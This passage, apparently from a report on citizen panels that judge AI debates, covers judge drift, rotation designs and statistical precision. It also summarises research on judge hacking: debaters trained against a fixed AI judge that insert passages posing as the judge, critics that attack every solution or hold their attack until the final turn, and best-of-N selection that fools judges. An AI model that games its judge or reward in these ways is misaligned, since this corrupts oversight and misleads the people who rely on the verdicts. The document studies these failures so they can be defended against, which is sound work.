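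Organisers could use newcomers to test why long-serving judges have changed. Suppose a panel's long-serving members have become much more willing to ban wood stoves. The organisers draw newcomers by lot and give half of them a two-day briefing on what the panel has learned about smoke and illness. Then everyone judges the same debate. If the briefed newcomers vote like the long-serving members and the unbriefed ones don't, information probably explains the change. If the long-serving members differ from both groups, something else about serving explains the difference, such as habit, dropout or closeness to the staff.

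Staff would write the briefing for this test and could slant it. Two days may also be too short to pass on good judgment that took a year to acquire, so any remaining difference would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a fault.

Dropout is a simpler case, because it changes the panel's verdicts without anyone having learned anything. It can't count as better judgment.

Some accurate knowledge also doesn't belong in a verdict. Chastain points out that an experienced Arkansas juror would probably know that a defendant who stays silent is often hiding a criminal record, and that prisoners served little more than a sixth of their sentences. Both facts could make a juror harsher, though neither is part of the evidence. Similarly, a long-serving debate judge might learn that the developer tends to ignore mild verdicts, and start giving harsher verdicts than they believe are right. Those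 verdicts would no longer express what a citizen thinks of the debate.

### Separating a changed judge from a changed public

Suppose a panel with fixed members gives 50% of its votes in its first month to the side arguing that an AI should never tell a white lie. A year later, on similar debates, it gives that side 65%. The public may have become 15 points stricter about honesty, or service may have made the judges 15 points stricter. The public could also have become 25 points stricter while service made the judges 10 points more lenient.

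More data from the same panel can't separate the effect of length of service from the effect of calendar time. Everyone joined on the same day, so each extra month of service is also an extra month on the calendar.

Staggered cohorts, meaning groups that join at different times, separate the effect of service from changes in public opinion. If a new cohort joins after a year and casts 60% of its votes for strict honesty, while longer-serving members cast 65% on the same debates, the public has apparently moved ten points since those members joined. Service has apparently added the other five.

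| Comparison | What differs between the groups | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New and long-serving members judge the same debate in the same week | Length of service, and who has stayed | Service or dropout has changed the panel |
| This year's newcomers and last year's newcomers judge the same debate, a year apart | The date | The public has changed |
| The same members judge similar debates a year apart | Both the date and their length of service | Either, or both |

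The method assumes that organisers recruit every cohort in the same way, so that any other differences between cohorts are due to chance. If the second cohort came from a different region or had better pay, its votes would reflect that too. Dropout also complicates the comparison, because the long-serving members are those who stayed. Halpern-Manners and colleagues dealt with this by comparing people who answered their survey in 2006 and 2008 with people who answered in 2008 and 2010. In 2008 one group was experienced and the other new, but both contained only people willing to answer twice. This approach needs at least three rounds, so a panel could not make the fairest comparison until its newcomers had served as long as the older members.

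Pew also compared cohorts. If service gradually made people more political, the earliest cohort should report the most interest in politics and each later cohort a little less. In August 2020, the newest cohort was highest at 60%, the earliest was at 55%, and those from 2018 and 2019 were at 51%. Of 35 such comparisons on this question, 29 showed no reliable difference.

If a rotating panel always has the same mix of new and experienced members, it can also cancel out any constant effect of service. The effect shifts every period's result by the same amount, so it disappears when organisers subtract one period's result from the next. Bailar made this argument about unemployment figures, but Solon later showed that it fails if the effect grows in proportion to unemployment. The effect in the Current Population Survey has also grown over the decades. A panel would therefore need to measure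 the gap between its new and experienced members regularly instead of assuming that it is constant.

Even a clear gap doesn't show which group is right. Krueger and colleagues tried to find out which households gave the best unemployment figure by comparing the households' figures with other economic measures. Figures from earlier interviews seemed to track these measures somewhat better, but giving those interviews more weight made no significant difference in the researchers' economic models.

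### Repeat debates

Comparisons between cohorts work best when every cohort judges the same debates. Ordinary debates change from month to month as the questions change and developers improve the debaters, so a shift in verdicts may come from a more persuasive AI system rather than a change in the judges. A repeat debate avoids this problem because organisers show the same saved transcript to successive groups of judges.

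NAEP, the national assessment of US schoolchildren, uses the same idea to check its markers. It mixes answers from an earlier year into the current year's pile and compares the two sets of scores. NCES, the government statistics agency that publishes the assessment, sets limits for the comparison. On questions with two or three possible scores, agreement between this year's and the earlier markers should be within 8 percent of the agreement among the earlier markers. A debate verdict has two possible outcomes, so a panel could start with a similar limit. Agreement alone doesn't show whether judges have become stricter or more lenient, so organisers would also have to count how many verdicts moved each way.

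The organisers' choice of repeats can make judges seem to have drifted when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which answers get one or two points, and the new markers give each score half the time regardless of the old score. If the sample contains fifty answers with each original score, the average doesn't change. If ninety of the hundred answers originally got two points, the new markers look much stricter. If eighty originally got one point, the same markers look lenient.

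The same thing would happen if organisers repeated only debates the cautious side had won. Some of those wins would be due to luck, so a new panel would award fewer of them to the cautious side even if nobody's standard had moved. Choosing repeats at random, regardless of verdict, avoids most of this.

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a stricter comparison that needs two sets of scores from the first occasion. In a debate panel, two separate groups would judge the same sample of debates at the start. For the debates that the first group awarded to the cautious side, organisers would compare how the second group voted then with how a new group votes now. They would do the same for the debates the other side won, then combine the results. In simulations, this method rarely raised false alarms and usually detected real drift, while the ordinary comparison was unreliable. Organisers have to plan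 for it before the first debate, because they cannot collect the second set of verdicts afterwards.

Repeated debates, like calibration debates, should go to judges who haven't seen them. On a panel that replaces a third of its members every six months, everyone who judged a debate has left after 18 months, and the organisers can use it again. Saved debates also become outdated. An argument about what AI systems can't do may sound absurd two years later, and a different verdict on it would then reflect better knowledge of AI rather than changed values. Debates about promises or fairness should stay usable for longer.

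Organisers could also use repeats with a fixed panel by drawing a one-off panel once or twice a year to judge the same debates. This costs extra, but it compares the permanent members directly with the public they are supposed to represent.

It is hard to say how much drift to expect. The testing company Measurement Inc. studied its own markers in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. Mathematics scores were stable, while essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The overall effect on a pupil's result was less than one point, on tests with a range of 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in finding little drift. Exam markers also have detailed instructions on what each score means, which help keep their scoring steady, and judges of value debates have nothing comparable.

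### How overlap affects precision

Replacing only part of a panel makes changes easier to measure but makes the panel's average opinion less precise, because successive panels share members.

Suppose each judge has a score for each period, such as the share of debates in which they sided with the more cautious answer. Let s² be the variance of these scores between judges, which measures how widely they differ. The average score of a panel of n judges drawn at random then has variance s²/n. If a share P of the judges stays on for the next period, and a judge's scores in the two periods have correlation r, the two panel averages tend to move together, with covariance Prs²/n.

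The variance of the measured change is the sum of the two periods' variances minus twice their covariance, which gives (2s²/n)(1 − Pr). For the average of the two periods, the covariance is added instead, which gives (s²/2n)(1 + Pr). Keeping members makes the estimate of change more precise because their personal leanings cancel out when organisers subtract one period from the other. It makes the average less precise because fewer different people contribute to it.

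The table works this out for 24 judges, the size of the Ostbelgien Council, assuming a correlation of 0.6.

| Design | Share of judges kept | Variance of the measured change | Variance of the two-period average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh panel each period | 0 | 0.083s² | 0.021s² |
| Rotating panel, a third replaced | 2/3 | 0.050s² | 0.029s² |
| Fixed panel | 1 | 0.033s² | 0.033s² |

A rotating panel of 24 measures change between the two periods as precisely as fresh panels of 40, but it measures average opinion over both periods only as precisely as fresh panels of about 17. A fixed panel of 24 measures change most precisely, but only among its own members, and that change includes the effects of serving on the panel.

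Official statisticians make the same trade-off. In Sweden's labour force survey, seven eighths of the people interviewed in one quarter are due to be interviewed again in the next. Using real survey data, Andersson, Andersson and Lundquist found in *Estimation of change in a rotation panel design* that the variance of the estimated quarterly change in employment was about 27% of what two separate samples would have given. For unemployment it was about 53%, because people move in and out of unemployment more often than work, so their earlier answers are a weaker guide to their later ones.

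Nobody knows the correlation for value debates. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.6, rotation would reduce the variance of the change by only 13%. Organisers can estimate the correlation from members who serve in both periods, but Andersson and colleagues warn that people who keep taking part tend to give steadier answers than those who don't. The estimate would therefore be too high, and the panel would seem better at detecting change than it is.

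### Why small drifts need many cohorts

The comparison between new and long-serving members is much more limited, because a third of a 24-seat panel is only eight people. Two groups of eight drawn by lot will differ by chance, and having them judge more debates doesn't remove that difference.

Suppose judges side with the cautious answer about half the time on average, and their true leanings have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Organisers compare eight newcomers with eight long-serving members and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of service at the usual false-alarm rate. If each person judges 25 debates, the effect must be about 25 points to be detected this reliably. With 100 debates it must be 22 points, and with 400 just over 21. Even with unlimited debates, it would have to be 21 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which eight people the lottery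 picked for each group.

A drift of 21 points would be obvious and alarming. To detect a five-point drift, organisers would have to average about 18 such comparisons if each used different people, which means 36 cohorts. They would need fewer comparisons if they used each cohort twice, first as newcomers and later as long-serving members, because much of each person's leaning cancels out. If judges' scores have a correlation of 0.6, about ten comparisons would be enough, which would take around five years on a panel that changes every six months.

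A large pool makes drift much faster to detect. Comparing just over 140 new judges with as many experienced ones on the same repeat debates could reveal a five-point drift in a week.

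## How AI debaters can learn the weaknesses of an unchanging panel

A panel could become easier to mislead even if its standard never drifted, because the debaters keep changing. Developers train debaters on the panel's verdicts, so whatever wins votes becomes more common in later debates. This is the intended result when good arguments win votes, but if a confident tone wins them, the training teaches debaters to sound confident.

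Judge hacking, in which a debater learns to exploit a judge's weaknesses, can build up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a judge trusts long answers slightly too much. The debater's longer answers then win a little more often. Training makes the debater write more answers like the winners, so its typical answer gets longer, and the next round of training starts from there. Nobody has to plan this, and the debater doesn't need to know the judge's weakness.

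Irregular mistakes do far less harm, because they reward good and bad answers about equally often. In a 2025 sketch of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, UK AISI's alignment team expects random errors to average out during training and worries only about systematic ones, such as a tendency to fall for emotional appeals. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats the two separately, since a method can overcome noise by asking people often enough but has to handle systematic errors in some other way.

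A small panel's mistakes are partly random and partly systematic. Suppose the lottery happens to pick several people who dislike technical language. Over many lotteries, such chance imbalances even out. But while those people serve, they bring the same dislike to every debate, and a debater can learn it as easily as a bias that everyone shares.

### Training against a judge that never changes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this loop directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's ratings serve as the reward during training. The Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as a judge that never changed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers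 used the correct answers only to measure results.

The study compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. In the third, an answer checker replaced the judge, which shows roughly how good the model could get with perfect feedback.

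| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Reliability of the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge after a critic's attack | 74.7% | Held steady for much longer |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | No judge |

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert passages written as if by the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

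Debate closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the answer checker, or about 45% of the gap. That figure is uncertain, because only one training run used the answer checker, and the researchers say their statistics overstate how certain the comparison is. They consider steady accuracy more important than the higher peak. For value questions they are surely right, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

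Slower learning may explain some of the steadiness. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But the solver and the critic seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up after that, so slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

Judging by another of their experiments, varying the topics would not protect a panel much. The researchers trained a model on a random fifth of the problems and tested it on problems it had not seen. Its skill at convincing the judge carried over better than its skill at maths. They attribute this to the judge making the same mistakes on every question, while each maths problem needs something different. A debater that learned a panel's weaknesses on questions of privacy could therefore exploit them on questions of honesty.

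In a preliminary test, hacking also emerged faster when the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions than when asked whether a single solution was right. A verdict on a value debate is also a choice between two sides, but the test lacked the main protection that debate offers, because neither side could attack the other's solution.

### Critics can hack the judge too

Adding a critic did not stop the hacking by itself. In early runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised anything longer. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless some rule restrains the players. A drawback of the caps is that a critic may need more than 100 words to explain a subtle mistake.

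The usual instructions told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only for votes against the solver.

Wells, Velja and colleagues trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker AI judge in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). After the first 50 steps of training, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, whatever its quality. In debates with four turns, the critic also learned to agree at first and save its attack for the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wrong rejections rose more slowly with a stronger judge.

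Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and spoke last. Speaking last can't explain everything, because the critic also did so in Kenton and colleagues' main debates, and their judge didn't have the same problem. Length limits, harder problems and stronger models are other possible reasons. Wells and colleagues report only one random seed, so luck could also explain part of the difference.

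The solver's accuracy kept rising even as the verdicts got worse. That may reassure a developer who wants only a better maths solver, but it is less reassuring for a citizen panel, because on a value question the verdict is the intended result.

Hearing a critic does not help every judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared judges' labels with and without a critic on code and logic problems, without training any models. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a tired panel member who repeats the last objection in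 their written reasons would be making the same mistake.

Hacking a judge does not require training the model. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, had a model write up to 20 answers to each of ten coding problems and kept the one the judge liked best. As the number of answers grew, the judge approved more of the selected answers, but fewer of them were right. Adding a critic removed the effect. A developer could unintentionally do the same to a citizen panel by testing several versions of a debater and releasing the one with the most wins.

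A judge that keeps learning may be harder to exploit. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeats the 2018 experiment in which programs reveal parts of an image to a judging program. With a judge that had stopped learning, verdicts got worse as a lone persuader became more capable, while verdicts after debates stayed about as accurate. When the researchers kept training the judge against the current agents, a lone persuader worked about as well as debate. Citizens judging value debates don't get the feedback they would need to learn this way.

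### Weaknesses that people share

The judges in the experiments so far were AI models, but Liu and colleagues tested people. Their study of detective-story debates is the best available measure of how far style alone can sway human judges. Each story had a known culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to rely on technical language, extra length, faulty logic or the influence of early information, while keeping the evidence almost the same. They applied each style to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

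People voted for the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used one of these styles, and 50% of the time when the opponent did. Half of that gap is the effect of one side using the style. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate this effect at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically reliable alone, so the study can't show which style works best.

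The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if its style moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore apply to arguments chosen because they work on AI judges, and milder or clumsier ones would probably have less effect. On the other hand, this was a single round of selection, and a debater in training goes through thousands. No debater in the study learned from people's votes.

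Recognising the manipulation seems to help judges resist it. The 88 people who correctly named the biased side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Only 30% could name the side, and only 11% could name the style. People already inclined to vote against that side may have been more likely to call it biased, so the gap doesn't prove that recognising manipulation protects a judge. If it does, experience could make judges more resistant, which would favour longer terms.

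Judges were also right more often when the true side spoke first, 63% of the time against 41%. The difference may be due more to the stories than to the order, because the true side spoke first in the same two of the four stories throughout. Organisers can keep speaking order from consistently favouring one side by drawing lots for who speaks first in each debate.

### What a jury averages out

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) studies debates that break a question into smaller and smaller claims. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that regular errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. It also predicts that a jury will help little if its members share a bias.

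Carro and colleagues tested this with juries of AI models. After deliberating, the accuracy of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. Seven judges based on a mixture of models and given different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. In the juries of identical judges, members in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain in any version.

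Larger AI juries add little accuracy because their members make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge AI juries was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. People's errors seem to overlap less, since pooling votes did help the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. But people certainly share some biases, and a larger panel does worse where those biases affect the verdict.

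Suppose each judge of a debate would be equally likely to vote for either side, but one side's style raises every judge's chance of voting for it by 8.6 percentage points. With one judge, that side wins 58.6% of the time. With 25 judges voting independently, it wins a majority about 81% of the time. Adding judges cancels errors that differ from person to person, so a small bias that all the judges share decides the result.

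### What rotation can fix

Rotating the panel removes some weaknesses but not others, and a short calculation shows which. A judge's response to a feature of style, such as a formal tone, is the number of percentage points by which it raises that judge's chance of voting for the side that uses it. The calculation assumes that an informal tone changes that chance by the same amount in the opposite direction. Across the public, responses have a mean of B, the shared bias, and a standard deviation of t.

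The average response of a panel of n randomly drawn judges is then B + e, where e is the panel's quirk, which depends on who happened to be drawn. Over many lotteries, e averages zero and has variance t²/n.

If a debater tries both tones before the panel and keeps the one that wins more votes, it gains |B + e| over a neutral tone. When B is zero and the quirk e follows a bell curve, the average gain is t√(2/(πn)), where n is the number of judges and t is the standard deviation of individual responses. For 24 judges that is about 0.16t, or 1.6 points if t is 10 points.

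With an entirely new panel, the tone a debater chose for the old one is as likely to hurt as to help, so the average gain is zero. If only a third of the seats change, the remaining members still account for two thirds of the old panel's quirk and the newcomers' responses cancel out on average, so the debater keeps two thirds of its gain.

The table adds two cases in which the public shares a bias, one of 2 points and one of 8.6 points, the size Liu and colleagues measured. It shows the debater's average gain in percentage points, for a panel of 24 and a t of 10 points, before the debater can adapt to the new members.

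| Seats replaced since the debater chose its tone | No shared bias | Shared bias of 2 points | Shared bias of 8.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| A third | 1.1 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| All | 0 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

Rotation makes no visible difference to the large bias. With the 2-point bias, the debater keeps only 1.3 points before a fresh panel, because in about one panel in six the panel's quirk outweighs the public's bias and the debater learns the wrong tone.

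Repeated rotation corrects that mistake. It stops debaters from adapting to particular panelists, but the quirks of ten separate panels also largely cancel out, so a debater trained on all their verdicts would almost always pick the tone that the public prefers. It would gain nearly the full 2 points before an eleventh panel.

If a formal tone wins votes from one panel after another, the panels plainly share a weakness. But a shared preference about the content of an argument may be exactly what panels are there to express. If appeals to fairness keep winning votes, for example, the public may simply care about fairness. Testing a debater on a fresh panel can show that its gain was not a quirk of the original panel, but not whether the remaining gain comes from a bias or a value. A better test is to compare votes on debates that differ only in one detail, at least when everyone agrees that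 the detail is irrelevant.

The calculation covers one feature, but a real debater could exploit many. Suppose there are twenty, each with no shared bias and a t of 5 points. If their effects add up, the debater gains about 16 points with the panel it trained on and, on average, nothing with a fresh one. Quirks that have little effect individually could therefore together decide many close debates.

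If debaters could write a separate version for each judge, they could tailor each one to how that judge responds. The average gain would then be about 0.8t, five times the gain against a panel of 24 reading the same text, and adding judges would not reduce it. Organisers should therefore give every judge the same transcript and tell the debaters nothing about who is judging.

The value of t is a guess because Liu and colleagues showed each person only one debate, which is enough to estimate the average response but not how much people differ. Measuring t would require a study in which each judge sees many debates, with the style switched between sides at random.

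### How quickly a debater could learn a new panel

So far we have assumed that the debater knows exactly how the panel responds. In practice it has to learn this from noisy votes. Suppose every debate is evenly balanced, the developer sees how many judges voted each way, and the debater uses each tone in half of the debates. If t is 10 points, 20 debates are enough to capture about two thirds of the possible gain from a quirk, and 200 debates are enough to capture about 94%.

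Real debates are not all evenly balanced, so learning would be slower. If the strength of a side's case varied from debate to debate by a standard deviation of 20 points, 500 debates would still be enough to achieve about 90% of the gain. A panel that judges 1,000 debates a year and changes a third of its members every six months hears 500 between changes, so a debater that trains on each verdict as it arrives could adapt to the new members well before the next change. Real training is less efficient than this simple comparison of two tones, but the developer would still have little reason to rely on six-monthly rotation to stop debaters from learning the panel's weaknesses.

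Whether debaters can exploit a panel's quirks depends more on when they are trained than on how long the panel's members serve. If a developer collects a panel's verdicts, dismisses the panel and only then trains the debaters, they never face the same judges again, and any quirks they learn from those verdicts give them no advantage on average. This is easy to do with one-off panels. A standing panel can get some of the same protection if the developer trains rarely and replaces many members just before each new debater arrives.

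When a lottery assigns cases across a large pool, a debater trained on the verdicts learns the average quirk of the whole pool, which is worth only about 0.05t with 300 members.

Debaters would probably not train directly on citizens' votes, because a panel couldn't judge enough debates. Even the main experiment by Wells and colleagues, which was small and cost about $250 per run, used 512 debates per training step. At that rate, 100 steps would take 51,200 debates, and a panel that judges 1,000 a year would need about 50 years to judge them. A developer would instead train a reward predictor to imitate the citizens, as Irving and colleagues proposed, and let the debaters practise against it.

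The predictor is an unchanging judge even if the citizens rotate, because it keeps the quirks of the people it learned from. Rotation protects the debates only if the developer regularly retrains the predictor on new members' verdicts. Combining the verdicts of several panels would dilute each panel's quirks, though older verdicts may no longer match what the public thinks. The predictor also makes errors of its own, which rotating the citizens will not remove unless the new verdicts happen to expose them.

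### Reusing a panel is like reusing a test

Machine learning researchers have met the same problem with test data. In a typical competition, entrants submit a program's answers to hidden questions and see their score on a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant can raise this score without learning anything. The entrant submits random answers many times, keeps the sets that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. If the entrant also reverses the sets that score below half, 500 random submissions to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions would raise the score from 50% to about 71%, but the score on new questions would still be 50%.

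Judges on a fixed panel are like the questions on a test, and a fresh panel is like a new test. The remedies researchers have found for problems with tests therefore suggest remedies for panels.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show an entrant a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Similarly, a panel's organisers could release verdicts without vote counts, which would give debaters less to learn from. The developer would also lose useful information, because a verdict of 13 to 12 should carry less weight in training than one of 25 to 0.

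*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) sets part of the data aside and limits what an analyst can learn from it. While the main data and the reserved data give similar results, the analyst sees only the main result. When they differ, the analyst sees the reserved result with random noise added. The equivalent for debates would be a small reserve panel that judges a sample of the same transcripts and whose votes are never used in training. If a new debater wins far more often before the sitting panel than before the reserve panel, it has probably learned the sitting members' quirks.

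These methods work best with large samples, and a panel of 24 would be a tiny test. A test also has right answers, so a new one shows what an entrant knows, whereas a new panel shows only what other members of the same public think, including any bias they all share.

The more promising remedies for shared biases change the debate. One is to cap length, as Kenton and colleagues did. When they also gave a weakened judge an extra round in which the solver could answer the critic, accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalising a critic whose objection turns out to be spurious. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges first rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. UK AISI's team raises the possibility of letting debaters block questions on which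 people are likely to be biased. On value questions, such blocking could easily remove the debates that organisers wanted citizens to judge.

### What evidence from AI judges means for people

The best evidence that debaters learn to exploit an unchanging judge during training comes from experiments with AI judges, while the evidence about people comes from debaters that did no training. Nobody has published an experiment that trains debaters on the votes of one group of people and then tests them on another group, so the size of the effect on citizens is unknown, even though both parts of the mechanism are well supported.

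A frozen AI model is an extreme case of an unchanging panel. In the DeepMind experiment, the same model cast every vote, so no other judge could catch its errors. It had no memory of earlier debates, so it could not detect a repeated trick, however often it had seen it. Human panelists differ from one another, remember earlier debates and get suspicious. They can also compare notes, which would help them catch repeated tricks but might lead them to vote more alike.

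The domain differs as well. Google DeepMind's summary of the work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes debate as a potentially hopeful direction for "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective truth, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

For the reward predictor, though, these results apply almost directly, because the predictor is itself an AI model that stays fixed while debaters train against it. A developer should therefore expect hacking there first and test for it by showing citizens a sample of the debates that the predictor has scored. If the debaters it scores highest stop winning with citizens, the predictor is the problem. If they keep winning, even with new panels, they may have become better debaters or found a weakness that the public shares, and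 more votes won't show which.

Experienced judges might still spot tricks that newcomers miss, so replacing members quickly could make a panel easier to fool. But judges gain experience more slowly than the debaters do. A citizen who judged all 1,000 debates in a year would have seen about as many as the debaters in the Wells experiment played in two training steps.

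## Capture by organisers, sponsors and outside interests

An AI debater can learn a panel's weaknesses only from its votes, but people can influence a panel more directly. A lobbyist can approach members at home, staff can slant the briefing, a confident member can lead the others, and a company that pays for the panel can decide which questions it hears.

Short terms leave lobbyists little time to get to know panel members, but they also leave members little time to notice if staff are steering them. Political theorists have argued about this trade-off mainly in connection with parliaments drawn by lot.

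### The case for short terms

Gastil and Wright (2018), in *Legislature by Lot*, proposed a parliament with one elected chamber and one drawn by lot. Owen and Smith, replying in the same issue of the journal *Politics & Society*, also want citizens drawn by lot to play a larger part in politics, but they think powerful interests could easily influence the second chamber as proposed.

Owen and Smith argue that the lottery protected equality in Athens only because members rotated quickly, jobs within each body were also assigned by lot, and tasks were narrow. Modern citizens' panels have similar protection, since most are one-off and the next panel usually has a different sponsor, organiser and facilitators. Owen and Smith know of no powerful body chosen by lot that lacked regular rotation.

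A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but the members still differ in confidence, education and political skill. Over a long term of service, the most skilled would tend to take the important posts, and outsiders would know whom to approach. Gastil and Wright's plan could speed this up, because sitting members could keep their favourite committee seats.

A small chamber with long terms is also easier to capture, because lobbyists have few people to win over and years to do it. Elected politicians face the same pressure, but their parties limit how freely they can vote, and rival parties watch each other for misconduct. Citizens drawn by lot have no parties to constrain or monitor them. Owen and Smith suspect that today's panels have escaped most of this pressure because they rarely decide anything important.

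When a chamber's members choose its topics, those whose ideas are rejected may form alliances or lose interest in the chosen topics. Setting an agenda also takes knowledge and leadership, which seem to require long terms and specialised roles, and these make a chamber easy to capture. Owen and Smith would therefore have someone else set the agenda and let the citizens judge the proposals.

The historical part of this argument is the weakest. A lack of precedents shows that nobody has tried long terms in a powerful body, not that long terms fail. Florence had very short terms, and the Medici still took control by choosing which names went into the bags for the draw. Ostbelgien's Council has since become a partial precedent for agenda-setting, though it only advises a small regional parliament. The points about skilled members and lobbyists are more convincing because they follow from ordinary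 incentives.

A panel that judges AI debates would already have a narrow task, so only the objection to long terms applies to it. But someone else then has to choose the debates, and that person could easily have more influence than any judge.

### A pool of 6,000

Owen and Smith propose a pool of at least 6,000 citizens, the size of the Athenian jury pool. They would prefer to make service compulsory, with exemptions for pressing personal or professional needs, and to pay members generously. The whole pool would meet only for training. Lotteries would then select some members, divide them into assemblies of 150 to 300, and assign each assembly an issue.

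An assembly would probably sit for no more than 25 days, the most that past citizens' assemblies on complex constitutional questions have needed. Anyone who served in one session would sit out the next, and the whole pool would change every one to two years. An independent office would run the system, draw facilitators by lot for each session, and appoint a board to oversee the learning materials and expert witnesses.

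Owen and Smith concede that officials or outside interests could still capture this office. They argue that the damage would be smaller because nobody could choose which citizens or facilitators went to which issue.

*Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People* (Shoemaker, 2024) adds a moral reason for rotating panel members quickly. An elected politician speaks for the people, and so has a higher political status than any single voter. If citizens rotate quickly through large panels, the panel represents the people and no member becomes part of a political elite.

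A pool of 6,000 citizens would be very hard to lobby. With 1,000 AI debates a year and twelve judges for each, the average member would judge two debates a year and have little chance to get better at it.

### The case for longer terms

Gastil and Wright want their chamber to weigh issues against one another and draft large reforms, which they think short-lived panels don't have time to do. They offer two possible terms. A two-year term, with an option to serve two more, would let people return to their jobs and families quickly, while those who want to make a bigger difference could stay. A five-year term would let members build up experience. Under both, new members would always sit alongside experienced ones.

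The philosopher Alexander Guerrero's *Lottocracy* (2024), as summarised in Scott's *Ensuring Fair Value*, proposes many small legislatures chosen by lot, each dealing with one issue. It argues that in elections, powerful people can influence who becomes a serious candidate and how politicians behave in office, while voters know too little to hold anyone to account. Choosing members by lot removes the first kind of influence, because nobody can groom a candidate in advance, but someone could still offer a sitting member a well-paid job.

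| Proposal | Length of service | How members change | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and Smith | One session, within a pool that lasts one to two years | The whole pool changes, and nobody serves in two sessions in a row | Judge proposals on one issue |
| Gastil and Wright, shorter version | Two years, with an option of two more | Groups overlap | All issues, including the agenda |
| Gastil and Wright, longer version | Five years | About a fifth each year | All issues, including the agenda |
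| Guerrero | Three years | A third each year | One issue per body |

The main worry about short terms is that inexperienced members will rely on officials. Gastil and Wright accept that a chamber drawn by lot would face this risk more than a professional parliament. To prevent it, they combine long terms with other safeguards. Members could dismiss staff they couldn't work with, and the parties in the elected chamber would offer competing interpretations of the same technical information.

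### Bribery when the partners keep changing

In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive posts to guard against corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn.

The participants were mostly students. Half played firms and half played officials, although the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the money, and the pair had a 0.3% chance of losing everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took three from each of the other 16 participants.

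In Abbink's bribery experiment, an official who cared only about money would accept the bribe and then choose the honest option, because returning the favour costs the official six talers. But if the same two players will meet again, returning the favour can bring in more bribes. Abbink compared 18 pairs who stayed together throughout with 54 people whose partner changed at random every round.

| Average per round | Same partner throughout | Random partner each round |
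|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Officials choosing the corrupt option | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Payoff per participant | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Abbink's 2004 article *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* reported that bribes fell by 44% and corrupt decisions by 67% when officials dealt with changing partners. Officials were also less likely to return the favour after a bribe, so the drop in offers probably explains only part of the fall in corrupt decisions.

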